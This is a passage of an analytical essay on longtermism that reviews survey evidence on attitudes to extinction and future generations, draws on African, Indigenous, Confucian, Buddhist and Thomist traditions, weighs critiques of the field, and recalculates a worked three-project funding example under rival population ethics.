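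People who agreed with the statements also did not reliably share longtermist priorities. In the second study, those who agreed more strongly tended to rank climate change higher among their extinction worries and artificial general intelligence lower. The first study had found a weak link between agreement and greater concern about AI. Both studies used samples from several years ago, so public concern about AI may have changed since.

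The order of the questions mattered too. Syropoulos and colleagues asked 903 people to respond to the seven statements for four dates, from 100 to 10,000 years ahead. Participants who started with 10,000 years showed about as much concern for that date as others showed for 100 years. Those who started with 100 years gave lower scores for more distant dates. Researchers who ask only about the remote future will therefore find more concern for it than those who also mention people living sooner.

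In follow-up work published in 2025 that reused some of the same samples, the team showed all the dates side by side, with the furthest a million years away. Most people's concern fell with distance, but between 17% and 23% of participants in the American samples kept a high level of concern at every date. The team calls this pattern impartial intergenerational beneficence. The share depends on where the researchers drew the line for "high", so it is only a rough estimate of how many people reject pure time preference.

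One of the 2025 studies also asked its 791 participants to divide 100 points of moral concern among groups that included family, strangers, animals and future generations. The impartial participants gave about 8 points to future generations and 61 to the people close to them. Everyone else gave about 4 and 70. Even people who say that distance in time makes no difference strongly favor their own circle when they have limited concern to divide, and they don't come close to treating the far future as the most important consideration.

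Americans may still care more about the future than other Americans think they do. In a 2026 article for The Conversation, the psychologists Kyle Fiore Law and Stylianos Syropoulos described two surveys with 1,000 American adults in total. On average, one group said that 28 future generations of 25 years each, or about 700 years, deserve moral concern. The other group guessed, on average, that the typical American would say 21. People also wanted elected officials to consider about 17 generations when making laws, but guessed that other Americans would choose about 13.

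Law and Syropoulos argue that people may keep quiet about long-term policies because they wrongly think their view is unusual. That is plausible, but people also tend to describe themselves as more virtuous than they are, so their guesses about others may be partly right. The surveys' list of generations stopped at 50, so they don't cover the timescales on which the longtermist calculation depends, such as a million years, or 40,000 generations.

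### Evidence from seven countries

Most of these participants were Americans or Britons who answer online surveys for small payments. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, a working paper from Japan by Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), covered more countries. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 3,619 people in China, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Respondents rated twelve principles about what we owe future people on a scale from 0 to 6.

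| Principle for people living today | Average score | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nature and society clean and orderly for future people | 5.21 | 1 |
| Avoid harming future generations | 5.10 | 2 |
| Ensure that our actions do not end humanity and civilisation | 5.06 | 3 |
| Maximise the total well-being of present and future people | 4.84 | 10 |
| Ensure that future generations are as well off as we are | 4.71 | 12 |

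Preventing extinction is popular in all seven countries, and judging policies by total well-being is somewhat less popular. The difference is small, since only half a point separates the highest-rated principle from the lowest. Respondents tended to rate most of the principles as good, even though some can conflict. The policy with the greatest total well-being, for example, may leave some generations much better off than others. The order also varied between countries. In India the total well-being principle scored slightly higher than the survival principle (5.17 against 5.13), while in Japan it scored lower (4.19 against 4.60).

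As worded, the survival principle covers humanity's end only if our own actions cause it. A person could therefore accept it as a duty not to destroy things and feel no duty to protect humanity from asteroids, let alone to bring trillions of people into existence.

Hiromitsu and colleagues also asked which principles would be persuasive if a government used them to justify a policy that required a sacrifice. One policy was a ban on a technology, such as AI, that would help people now but harm future people. Respondents could choose several principles: 36% chose the harm principle, 33% the survival principle and 24% the total principle. When the policy was a tax rise to fight climate change, 332 people found none persuasive, though many of them had earlier rated the principles favourably. In explaining their answer, 18% of this group mentioned tax, compared with 3% of everyone else.

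Surveying seven countries is better than surveying two, but an online panel still misses many people. About 85% of the Chinese respondents had a university degree and 92% lived in cities. The researchers adjusted for education and urban residence when they compared countries, but adjustment can't reveal the opinions of people the survey didn't reach.

### What philosophers believe

Philosophers are divided over the main theories in ethics. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* report the views of 1,785 philosophers in 2020. In the survey, 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Deontology, which centres on duties and constraints, had 32%, and virtue ethics 37%. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and only 21% chose consequentialism alone.

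Total utilitarianism is one kind of consequentialism, so 31% is a generous upper limit on its support. The survey had no question on population ethics, so it doesn't measure how many philosophers accept the total view. A deontologist could accept the total view about which outcomes are better and still deny that we must always bring about the best one.

The figures on transhumanist themes are more mixed than Cremer and Kemp's label might suggest. Of the philosophers who answered each question, 64% thought human genetic engineering permissible, and slightly more would choose immortality (45%) than would refuse it (41%). If a person's brain were replaced with a digital copy, 54% thought the person would die and 27% thought they would survive. This need not count against the scenarios with digital minds, because a copy might be conscious without being the same person. Asked about consciousness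 in future AI systems, 39% leaned towards thinking that some will be conscious, 27% leaned against, and the rest took neither side. The largest estimates of future lives therefore depend on digital minds being conscious, a possibility philosophers disagree about.

### Who works on existential risk

The last group in the experiments on extinction offers some indication of who is drawn to existential-risk research. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. Their average age was 30.5, and 14% were women. Without any prompting, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad, about four times the share among the British or American public.

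The researchers included only respondents who put existential risk first, and these 71 people were not a sample of people who work in the field. The result is still informative about recruitment. If people enter a field because they find extinction uniquely bad, most of their colleagues will agree with them, and they may come to see that premise as obvious, even though most of the public does not accept it unprompted.

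The field also depends on a few large funders, so a researcher who loses the confidence of one has few others to ask. Syropoulos and his co-authors name Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund as typical destinations for longtermists' donations. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business financed the Future Fund, which closed when the business collapsed in 2022. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has drawn most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

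Cremer and Kemp say they faced this problem themselves. When they released their paper in 2021, they wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is one side of a largely private dispute, and a colleague who advises against publishing a paper may simply think it is bad. The effective altruism movement also offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of itself in 2022. Such prizes help, but a critic who needs another grant next year still has a reason for caution, even if no funder has ever punished anybody for dissent.

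### Whether it matters that few people agree

One reply to this evidence is that a view's popularity does not show that it is true. A commenter on the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* notes that ordinary views look inconsistent, and that philosophers could reasonably discount the opinions of people who don't know the literature. For example, hardly any philosopher would defend adding unhappy people to raise an average, though survey respondents approved of it. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether utilitarianism or our intuitions are at fault when the two clash, and a survey can't settle that. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that even their survey of professionals, *Philosophers on Philosophy*, is a guide to philosophical truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

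The reply is correct, but it helps longtermists less than they might want. Philosophers also rely on intuitions, including the intuition that Parfit's second war is so much worse than his first. The experts are also divided, so the public has no consensus to defer to. And the surveys can answer some questions that don't depend on which theory is true. A foundation that says it acts on behalf of humanity is making a claim about what people want, and so is a minister who says that voters will accept higher taxes to protect distant generations.

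The other reply is that a minority may rightly specialise in what everyone else neglects. A charity for a rare disease doesn't need staff whose priorities match the nation's, and its patients would be worse off with such a staff. By the same reasoning, the few people who find extinction uniquely bad are the natural ones to spend their careers preventing it, and the public benefits from their work even if it doesn't share their reasons.

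This reply is stronger, particularly if the neglect is an oversight. The evidence suggests that some of it is, since Americans in the first extinction study wanted governments to give prevention more priority than they do. But some of the neglect may reflect a difference in values, because most people did not find extinction uniquely bad unless a prompt or an optimistic forecast led them to. In that case, a specialist who calls the subject neglected is partly saying that other people have different priorities.

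How much the specialists' values matter also depends on what they do. Donors who pay for a telescope to look for asteroids impose almost nothing on anybody else. But when specialists advise a government to move money out of health care or put laboratories under surveillance, the burden falls on people who reject their values. Specialisation justifies having longtermist researchers, but not treating their ranking as everyone's. A funder that appeals to specialisation could at least pay some people who reject the researchers' premises to check the work.

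## Adding moral traditions the standard case leaves out

Surveys show that people in many countries want to protect future generations, but they give less evidence of why. The reasons matter because they lead to different priorities. Someone who wants to protect the future because it could hold 10^24 people will give up a great deal for a small cut in the risk of extinction. Someone who wants to honour ancestors or obey God may dread extinction just as much but find that number irrelevant.

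The table gives the reasons of particular thinkers, and others in the same traditions disagree with them. Few of these thinkers have ranked risks, so the last column is mostly inferred from their arguments.

| Tradition | Main reason to protect the future | Does the reason grow with the number of future people? | Likely effect on a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| African relational ethics | The unborn belong to the community and have dignity | Only slightly, since each generation's claim is to have its basic needs met | Raises land, climate and present poverty; lowers population control |
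| Potawatomi and Haudenosaunee thought | The living have responsibilities to ancestors and descendants | No | Raises the loss of particular peoples' ways of life; lowers emergency measures without consent |
| Confucian | Children owe it to their parents to continue the family | No | Raises falling births and replacement by machines; lowers sacrifices for remote strangers |
| Buddhist | Compassion for beings who suffer | Yes for suffering, but not for adding happy lives | Raises war and futures full of suffering |
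| Catholic (Thomist) | Humanity must fulfil the role God gave it | In one of three arguments | Raises extinction through our own technology; rules out killing or lying to prevent it |

### Ancestors, the living and the unborn

*Ubuntu* is a southern African term for the kindness and respect through which someone becomes fully a person. In *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations*, Nyamudo (2026) uses this idea to argue that people not yet born have the same dignity as the living, because they belong to the community and influence what it does. He borrows an example from the philosopher Clark Wolf, in which Thomas, a castaway, lives alone on an island with a renewable resource. Thomas knows that another castaway will arrive when he dies, then another, without end. The resource would give each of them a long and comfortable life if they used it sustainably. Thomas uses it up to live better,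 and nobody after him survives.

Thomas wrongs people who will arrive whatever he does, so the example supports a duty to leave later people enough to live on, but gives little support to a duty to bring trillions more into existence. Nyamudo also quotes Kevin Behrens, who bases duties to descendants on gratitude to past generations and on the belief that land belongs to every generation. Behrens thinks the most a generation could ask of its predecessors is that they anticipate its basic needs and try to make sure these can always be met.

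On this view, relieving poverty and protecting the future are partly the same task. Nyamudo says African governments should plan for later generations without waiting to solve poverty and unemployment first, but he also thinks that leaving those generations destitute would fail them. He wants poor people to be able to afford land, and he thinks it wrong for the South African state to discourage them from having children. He would think a ranking badly designed if it made bednets compete with protecting the long term.

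Ubuntu ethics is harder to apply to the very distant future. Nyamudo says that genuine communal relationships take a long time to form. Wright (2022), in *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics*, summarises a talk in which the philosopher Thaddeus Metz considered whether to save one's mother or a stranger. On the Ubuntu view, one should save one's mother because of the long-standing tie. Nobody has such a tie with a person living a million years from now, so applying Ubuntu to that person depends largely on Nyamudo's claim that the unborn are already members of the community.

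Duties to the dead avoid this problem and do not require belief in ancestral spirits. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision by humanity to die out would wrong the forebears who sacrificed their lives and livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. The strength of this reason to avoid extinction depends mainly on what earlier people gave up, so it does not require an enormous future population.

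*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a paper in which Sabelo Mhlambi proposes Ubuntu as a framework for governing AI. Mhlambi sees personhood as something people gain, lose and regain through how they treat their community, and he would judge AI by its effects on social progress, social harmony and human dignity. An AI system that set neighbours against each other would fail this test even if it threatened no one's survival.

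### Peoples who have already lived through an ending

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argues in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) that stories about a coming climate apocalypse tend to leave out peoples who have already been through an apocalypse. Colonial violence transformed their societies, and their ancestors would probably have seen the present as a dystopia.

Whether the European colonization of the Americas counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people in the Americas died in the century or so after Europeans arrived, around 90% of the people there and 10% of humanity. This was a global catastrophe by the death threshold that Cremer and Kemp use as an example. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe exclude it, because humanity as a whole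 kept its potential. Someone who believes that each people's world has a value no other people can replace would say that many existential catastrophes have already happened.

Responsibility to descendants has a long history among the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of nations in what is now New York State and Canada. Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, wrote in 1980 that chiefs must consider the seventh generation in every decision. At 25 years each, seven generations span about 175 years, far less than the million years in the longtermist calculation. The number may not be essential, since the English version of the confederacy's Great Law that Arthur Parker published in 1916 requires leaders to keep the unborn in view but sets no limit on how far ahead. Neither Lyons's version nor Parker's makes the duty stronger if the coming generations are larger.

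In *Too late for Indigenous climate justice* (2020), Whyte argues that urgent climate action will probably harm Indigenous peoples again unless relationships of consent, trust and accountability exist first, and those take time to build. If so, emergency powers and hurried engineering projects would rank lower among possible remedies. The argument is weaker for a hazard that leaves no time for this, such as an asteroid a year away, though that is a reason to start building trust before anyone finds one.

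### Confucian and Buddhist reasons

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, said that having no descendants is the worst of the three ways to fail one's parents. This is a reason to prevent extinction in any form, including a slow fall in births that kills nobody. It would probably count against replacement by artificial minds too, since they would not continue anyone's family. But a family continues as long as each generation has children, so the reason is no stronger for a large future population than for a small one.

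Mencius also attacked the followers of Mozi, who taught equal concern for everyone. He thought this amounted to denying one's own father, and that concern should begin with the family and extend outwards. A Confucian of this kind would resist asking living parents to make large sacrifices for remote strangers. Mozi's followers judged policies by their benefits, which included wealth, social order and a large population, so their reasoning was closer than Mencius's to that of longtermists. A funder who quotes Mencius as representative of Chinese thought leaves out Mozi's followers.

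Early Buddhist teaching aims at release from suffering and from the cycle of rebirth, which makes it hard to treat more births as an achievement. Buddhists also teach that a human birth is rare and precious, because humans are well placed to reach awakening. A Buddhist could therefore see extinction as the loss of a great opportunity and still worry more about a vast future full of suffering.

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) use a Buddhist story to warn against "calamity thinking" about AI. A ripe fruit falls on a hare, who decides the earth is ending and starts a stampede. In the traditional story, a lion, the Buddha in an earlier life, stops the animals, takes the hare back to the tree and finds the fruit. The full story thus supports checking an alarm rather than spreading or dismissing it, so a careful risk analyst could cite it as easily as a sceptic.

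### Aquinas on human extinction

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) starts from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work still shapes Catholic thought. Riedener considers only cases in which humans cause their own extinction and no other intelligent beings replace them, and gives three arguments that this would be gravely wrong.

His natural-law argument rests on Aquinas's belief that natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children, reveal God's plan. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, and extinction would be a total and irreversible failure to fulfil it. The argument from humility concerns pride, which Aquinas thought the gravest sin. A species that died from a technology it believed it could control would have overestimated its powers. It would also have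 made a decision about life and death that belongs to God, for perhaps 10^17 possible people. Finally, Aquinas held that God made humans in his own image and that they are the most valuable part of the physical creation, so without them the universe would lose a whole kind of goodness.

Only the argument from humility relies on the number of people. The other two would hold even if humanity could expect to last only a few more centuries.

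Riedener also gives the duty an unusual priority. Utilitarians treat preventing extinction and helping the poor as two ways of doing good, and weigh one against the other. Riedener treats avoiding self-inflicted extinction as a duty not to cause harm through carelessness. He compares humanity to a driver who speeds through a crossing to reach a meeting on time. The driver can't make up for the danger by giving to charity, and Riedener thinks humanity can't make up for recklessness with technology by relieving poverty.

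The driving comparison is convincing for those who create the risk, such as AI companies, weapons laboratories and the governments that oversee them. It is less convincing for a nurse choosing between two charities. Riedener responds by treating humanity as a single agent, but what humanity must do doesn't settle what each person must give. His test for due care also compares an action's expected good with its expected harm, so his account still depends partly on weighing outcomes.

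This reasoning would rank AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons above asteroids even if all were equally likely to cause extinction, because Riedener thinks allowing a natural extinction might be less grave than causing one. Thomists also may not kill, lie or steal to reduce a risk. Riedener leaves open whether humans who turned themselves into a non-human AI would be abandoning their purpose or fulfilling it.

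Christians disagree about much of this. Riedener notes that Saint Paul seems to have thought it best for everyone to be celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil. Some believers may trust God to prevent extinction, but Riedener replies that Christians still take precautions such as checking their brakes. He doubts that Christian love gives us reason to create happy people, as opposed to making existing people happy. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, a forum post, is more sympathetic to longtermism, and its author is researching how the Catholic Church could help advocate existential security.

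Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. As a formal letter of papal teaching, it has an authority among Catholics that a philosopher's working paper lacks. A technology can degrade people without killing them, so the encyclical's theme gives Catholics a reason to make AI a high priority even if they think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and that reason does not depend on how many people will ever live.

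### How consulting traditions goes wrong

The easiest mistake in adding a moral tradition is to treat one author's views as those of a whole continent. Nyamudo's main example is South Africa. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025), Metz describes his own theory as informed by values prominent in African philosophy and in some other traditions of the global South, a much more modest claim than saying what Africans believe. In the forum post *essays on longtermism 2*, the writer wants longtermism to take hold in Africa and treats uncertainty about the future as a reason to plan more wisely.

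Disagreements within a tradition can also change the result. Metz does not want to base morality on metaphysics, but Flikschuh (2025) argues in *How not to ground an African moral theory* that he does so when he derives people's moral status from their properties. The dispute matters for risk policy because it bears on whether ancestors are present members of the community with claims of their own or only people whom we remember with gratitude. A community that believes its ancestors are present members would have to answer to them if it ended its line of descent.

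Selective quotation is harder to spot. Riedener openly sets aside Aquinas's views on suicide, contraception and the use of animals, and argues that the core ideas hold without them. A longtermist who quotes only Riedener's conclusion, that reducing existential risk is extremely important, leaves out the limits on how we may reduce that risk and the focus on harm we ourselves cause. One safeguard is to ask at least two scholars who disagree with each other which dangers they fear and which remedies they would refuse. Agreement among thinkers with such different reasons strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but it doesn't mean they endorse other longtermist priorities.

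### The charge that longtermism serves the powerful

Other critics object mainly to whom longtermists help. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that longtermism diverts attention from present misery and leaves unjust economic structures alone, which makes it attractive to people who grew rich from those structures. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under one acronym. They trace the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm to marginalised people.

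Some of these claims concern motives and interests. Crary points out that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and she thinks donors enjoy seeing themselves as saviours of the world. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere, but her main claim is about why their ideas attract money, and it could be true even if all of them were sincere. Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when AI companies lead the debate about the ethics of a technology they profit from.

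Longtermists can fairly reply that such facts can't show a ranking is wrong, because an argument may be sound even if a rich person favours it. But the facts do give an outsider a reason to check the ranking's inputs, especially where the funder has a stake in the answer and the evidence is thin, as it is for AI.

Crary objects that longtermists judge the world from an abstract "point of view of the universe", from which they cannot see injustice. Two societies could have equal well-being even though one took its land from the other, and measuring total well-being would not reveal the theft. She is right about the total, but this does not show that concern for the far future cannot be combined with concern for justice. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer argue that effective altruists can evaluate social movements as well as single interventions. Crary replies that their detached method prevents them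 from understanding the wrongs that such movements fight.

Crary also questions the low rank of climate change. Ord thinks environmental damage is unlikely to cause extinction directly and more likely to cause political instability that leads to other dangers. Crary asks why that should make it less urgent. An analyst can answer her within the longtermist method. If climate change raised the chance of a war that ends humanity from 1% to 1.5%, it would deserve as much weight as a separate hazard with a 0.5% chance of doing so, but a list of only direct causes would omit this effect.

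Crary credits Torres with a graver charge, that enormous numbers of future people could justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that concern for the long term does not justify violating people's rights. But help can be directed away from the people who need it most without violating anyone's rights. The original reasoning in Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which Crary cites, would do this. Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries is substantially more important for humanity's future, because people there are more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that those lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that it is generally best for public health to put worse-off countries first.

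The charge that focusing on existential risk distracts from present problems is partly true of money, because money spent on one cause is unavailable for another. Jecker and colleagues report that MacAskill concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from present concerns, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risk. Public attention may work differently. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that, in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risks from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test whether legislators or donors respond the same way.

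Longtermists also counter that their critics favour the few people alive now over the many yet to be born. MacAskill compares longtermism to the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights. Jecker and colleagues answer that those campaigns addressed the injustices of their own time as well as helping the next generation. They add that people who never exist are not wronged by not existing. This argument does not justify neglecting people already alive whom a catastrophe would kill, and Jecker and colleagues themselves want society to take existential risk seriously alongside other harms.

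The two sides sometimes want similar policies. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, so researchers should build AI for specific tasks. A longtermist who fears losing control of a general system could support the same approach.

### The Statement on Pluralism

Researchers within the field have made some of these criticisms too. In May 2023, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held a workshop on pluralism. Eighteen people then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023). The signatories included Thorstad, a critic of several longtermist arguments, and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute. Some define existential risk by humanity's lost potential, while others see it as inseparable from threats to particular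 communities and "worlds".

They argue that the evidence is too sparse to justify a single approach, that disagreement can produce ideas nobody would reach alone, and that broad coalitions have more political power. They also say that none of them can be certain which ethical view is right. They want more work from fields such as anthropology and peace studies, and more dialogue with people outside the United States and northern Europe. Their boldest proposal is to spread the power to support different approaches across the community instead of leaving it with a few funders. They admit that this would take time and money, create conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

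Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum quickly objected. One wanted the signatories to list which neglected views deserve another look and which should stay neglected. Another suspected that "diversity" meant more left-wing environmentalism, since nobody was proposing to recruit supporters of Donald Trump. A third, who knew the Cambridge centre, said that one activist group there had crowded out quieter dissenters. These challenges are fair, because any pluralist programme must decide whom to include, and the Statement has no rule for this. None of the institutions listed beside the signatures is African or Asian, so the group was far from meeting its own standard.

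The effects so far are hard to trace, partly because the signatories set no targets. A forum post of April 2024, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting*, links to the Statement and takes up its call for a wider range of methods. Thorstad went on to co-edit *Essays on Longtermism*, a similarly mixed collection. The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the workshop's two hosts, closed within a year, in April 2024. None of this changed who controls the field's money.

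## Recalculating the ranking under rival population ethics

Moral traditions disagree about how much good it does to bring a happy person into existence. Unlike many of their disagreements, which have no common unit, this one can be expressed in numbers, so anyone who doubts a ranking can recalculate it under several answers and see which projects move up or down.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of three equally priced projects. Eight billion people are alive, and Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is that 10^14 more can be expected if humanity survives. A shelter would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. A vaccine would save 50,000 living people. A set of safety standards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making every future life 0.1% better. Every life is equally good and counts as 1. Saving a person also counts as 1, which slightly overstates the value of the shelter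 and the vaccine, since the people they save have already lived part of their lives.

### Views that score whole populations

Let n be the number of people who ever live and a their average lifetime well-being, on a scale where a life below zero is not worth living. The total view ranks outcomes by V = n × a. On this view the shelter is worth a millionth of 10^14 lives, or 100 million, and the 8,000 living people it saves in expectation add very little to that total. The vaccine is worth 50,000. The standards are worth 10^14 × 1/10,000 × 0.001, or 10 million.

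Greaves explains the intuition behind the total view in *Population axiology*. If extra people enjoy their lives and their arrival harms nobody, it is hard to see how the world has become worse, and more of a good thing is usually better. The view is also convenient because each life adds separately to the total, so a funder can ignore anyone the decision doesn't affect, including medieval peasants and the inhabitants of other planets.

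The main drawback of the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A world of 10 billion people with superb lives, worth 100 each, has a total welfare of 10^12. A world of 10^14 people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.02 each, has a total of 2 × 10^12 and therefore counts as better. Some philosophers accept this conclusion and attribute our revulsion to bias, for instance a poor grasp of very large numbers.

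On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds a critical level c, so V = n × (a − c). If c is 0.5, each future person contributes half as much and the shelter's future benefit falls to 50 million, but the shelter still ranks first. If c is 0.9, the benefit is 10 million, level with the standards. The benefit is negative if c is above 1. At 1.2, for example, helping humanity to survive does as much harm as destroying 20 million good lives. The scores for the vaccine and the standards don't change with c, because those projects affect how well people live but not how many there are.

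A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion as Parfit stated it, because a huge population with welfare just above zero has negative value. But it implies the sadistic conclusion, that adding miserable people can be better than adding a larger number of people whose lives are worth living. With c at 0.5, adding 1,000 people whose lives are worth 0.4 lowers V by 100, while adding ten people in misery, at −1 each, lowers it by only 15. Greaves describes a dilemma in which a low critical level allows something very close to the repugnant conclusion and a high one makes the sadistic conclusion worse. There is also no natural scale for choosing c. An analyst who reports only the shelter's 100 million has in effect set c at zero.

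On the average view, V = a, and the size of the population has no value of its own. This also avoids the repugnant conclusion, and it fits the intuition that doubling the number of equally happy people doesn't make a world twice as good. But the average view leads to the sadistic conclusion too, since adding one miserable person can lower the average less than adding a hundred fairly happy ones. It also makes the value of a new life depend on how well strangers' lives go. If everyone else who ever lives has a life worth 1, future people at the same level don't change the average, so their lives add nothing to the shelter's value.

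### Views that ask who is better off

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Under a narrow person-affecting view, which takes this literally, we compare outcome A with outcome B by adding up the difference in well-being (A minus B) for each person who exists in both and ignoring everybody else. The shelter then scores 8,000, a millionth of the people now alive, and the vaccine ranks higher with 50,000.

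The best argument for this view is that someone who dies because they lacked a vaccine has lost something and so has grounds for complaint, while a possible person whom nobody creates never exists to lose anything.

The standards score zero because of the non-identity problem. They affect who is born, so after a few generations hardly anybody exists both with and without them, and hardly anybody is better off because of them. Many people find this result unacceptable. Greaves argues against the view that only people alive today matter by describing a choice between two futures of equal size, one full of bliss and the other of torment. If the two futures share no inhabitants, the narrow sum is also zero, so the narrow view gives no reason to prefer the bliss.

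A wide person-affecting view compares people by number instead of identity. People who exist in both outcomes are "necessary", and the rest are "contingent". The value of A over B is the total gain to the necessary people plus m × (average well-being of the contingent people in A − the same average in B), where m is the number of contingent people in whichever outcome has fewer. The extra people in the larger outcome add no value if their lives are good. Since the standards improve the lives of as many people as would have existed anyway, they score the full 10 million, and the shelter stays at 8,000.

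| Score in good lives | Total | Critical level of 0.5 | Narrow person-affecting | Wide, no weight to adding lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 100 million | 50 million | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Vaccine | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Safety standards | 10 million | 10 million | 0 | 10 million |

The same facts produce a different top choice under the total, narrow and wide views. The ranking under each view also depends on the figures. If the shelter cut the risk by seven in a million instead of one, it would save 56,000 living people in expectation and rank above the vaccine even on the narrow view. A person-affecting funder may therefore still put extinction near the top if the risk is large enough and prevention cheap enough to be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

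The wide view gives up part of the argument from complaints, because people with good lives could not complain about the weaker standards if they would not have existed under the stronger ones. Its neutrality about adding people also causes a logical problem, which Greaves credits to the philosopher John Broome. Suppose that adding a person at wellbeing level 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person at level 100. Then the two additions must be equally good, which is plainly false.

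Defenders can reply that "neither better nor worse" does not mean "equally good", or they can let the comparison between two options depend on what else is available. If a funder accepts the second reply, a new proposal may reverse the order of two projects already on the list.

Better formulas will not remove all these problems. Parfit, Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that no ranking of populations can meet certain sets of attractive conditions at once, such as avoiding the repugnant and sadistic conclusions while never preferring an unequal world with less well-being. Arrhenius proved similar results about what we ought to choose, so rejecting consequentialism doesn't avoid the difficulty. A funder must either decide which condition to give up or weigh the views together. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* shows that weighing them by expected value favours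 the total and critical-level views when enough lives are at stake.

### When the rest of the universe counts

Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that even the average view may not avoid the longtermist's enormous numbers. They consider the background population, meaning everyone whose existence and well-being don't depend on what we choose. If the background is large enough, the average view ranks our options as a critical-level view would, with c equal to the background's average well-being.

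Adding x people with average well-being a to a background population of z people with average well-being c changes the overall average by x(a − c)/(x + z). When z is vastly larger than x, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on x(a − c), which is the critical-level formula.

One of Tarsney and Thomas's examples starts with 10 billion people at well-being 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or leave them alone and create new people at 1.5. If no one else exists, the average view favours raising the existing people, however many new people we could create. But suppose we could create 100 billion, and there is also a background population of other creatures whose well-being averages zero. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, about 4.3 billion such creatures are enough to make the average view favour creating the new people instead.

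The real background is much larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived and died in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, assuming a population of 100 billion wild mammals and a death rate of 10% a year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. Most of these animals died young, so their average well-being was probably close to zero.

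In the three-project example, 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals outnumber the future people by 6,600 to one. If the mammals' average well-being is zero, the scores for the shelter, the vaccine and the standards are in the same proportions under the average view as under the total view, and the shelter ranks first.

Tarsney and Thomas test how much the size of the background matters by asking how much well-being the present generation should give up to slightly reduce a 50% risk of extinction. They assume 10 billion people now at well-being 1, 10^17 future people at 2, and a background at zero. If the risk would fall by one in a billion and there were no background, the average view would justify each living person giving up 0.0000002% of their well-being. With 10^13 background creatures, this rises to 0.0004%, and with 10^20 it rises to 2%, almost exactly what the total view would justify. The figure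 of 10^13 is their most cautious estimate of the background, which counts only mammals, treats them all as mice, and gives each mouse less weight for its small brain and short life.

A supporter of the average view could count only people we can affect, which would exclude the dead and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of improving the world as a whole and can set people with identical values against each other. In their example, Ann can create one person with welfare 0 now or one with welfare −1 later. After she chooses, Bob will create either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. Both want the highest average welfare among the people they can still affect.

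If Ann creates the person at zero now, Bob will no longer count that person and will choose the single life at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the miserable person later, Bob will choose the three lives at 5 to dilute the misery, which gives Ann an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the miserable person, although both of them would have preferred the person at zero followed by the three lives at 5.

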